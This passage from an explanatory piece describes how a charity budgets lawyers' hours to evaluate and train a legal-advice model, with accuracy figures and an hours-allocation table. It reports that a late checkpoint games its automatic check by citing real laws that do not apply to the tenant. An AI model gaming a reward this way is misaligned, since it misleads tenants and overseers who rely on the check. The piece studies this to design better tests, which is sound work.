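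The lawyers first spend 5 hours judging 60 old drafts for which the charity already has trusted verdicts. On the 40 drafts about deadlines, the check is right 38 times and the lawyers 36 times. On the other 20, where the answer depends on the tenant's circumstances, the check is right 12 times and the lawyers 17 times. Using the check for deadlines and the lawyers for the rest would give 55 correct verdicts, compared with 50 for the check alone and 53 for the lawyers alone. From then on, the lawyers label only drafts about circumstances.

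They then spend 6 hours writing 12 example replies. Across four pairs of runs from the same checkpoint, the examples raise the score by 6 points, with a standard error of 2. A two-hour review halfway through, in which a lawyer chooses the next topic to train on, adds 1 point with the same standard error, so the team can't tell whether it helps.

After reinforcement learning, the examples' advantage shrinks from 6 points to 1 because the runs without them catch up. Before that stage, the examples added 5 points on held-out questions about mobile homes, a subject none of them covered. The gain carries over to new questions but doesn't last, so the team plans to use the same 12 replies again at the end of training before paying for more.

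For the last test, the lawyers spend 7 hours rating 28 drafts from each of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Drafts that pass the automatic check | Drafts that the lawyers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 18 of 28 |
| Middle | 88% | 21 of 28 |
| Late | 94% | 16 of 28 |

A fall from 21 to 16 could be chance, so the lawyers read the rejected drafts again. Nine of the 12 from the late checkpoint cite a real law that does not apply to the tenant, compared with two of the seven from the middle checkpoint. The model has learned to add references that pass the check. More labels or examples would not remove this reward, so the largest share of the remaining time goes to writing tests that check whether a cited law applies to the tenant.

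| Use of the remaining 80 hours | Equal division | After these results | If the examples had lasted and the check had held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| Labels | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Test-writing | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| Mid-run review | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Final audit | 16 | 26 | 20 |

The measurements show which way to move the hours, but the team has to judge how many to move. The first hour on any task usually achieves more than the thirtieth, so the team should move time in small steps and measure again. It keeps 4 hours for mid-run review and uses them only if the check and the lawyers' ratings start to diverge again.

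The lawyers can use their audit hours more efficiently by checking some kinds of drafts more often than others. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops methods for staying within a fixed budget by buying expensive ratings only where they are worth the cost. For example, the lawyers could read every draft about eviction and one in ten of the others, then count each draft from the one-in-ten sample ten times when they estimate the overall error rate.

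### What the tests can miss

The five tests examine one input at a time. The benefit of more examples might have lasted if the better legal tests had already been in place, but the charity would have to try both together to find out. It could try more combinations on a smaller model, but the results might not carry over to the full-sized one. The results also go out of date as the model improves and the lawyers gain practice or get tired.

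Rare failures are even harder to detect. At 12 drafts an hour, the lawyers can audit 312 drafts in 26 hours. If they find no serious errors in a random sample of that size, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. A model that answers 50,000 questions a year could still make nearly 500 serious errors in that time.

These figures assume that the lawyers would recognise the error. Suppose a tenant mentions in passing that her landlord can read her email, and the model offers to email her a draft complaint. The legal advice is correct, so the automatic check passes it, and a lawyer reading for legal mistakes may approve it too. If nobody thought to include such a case, all five tests can give good results even though the problem remains. The charity could ask a support worker to read ordinary drafts without a checklist, but if one question in 10,000 is like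 this, a sample of 312 has only about a 3% chance of including one.
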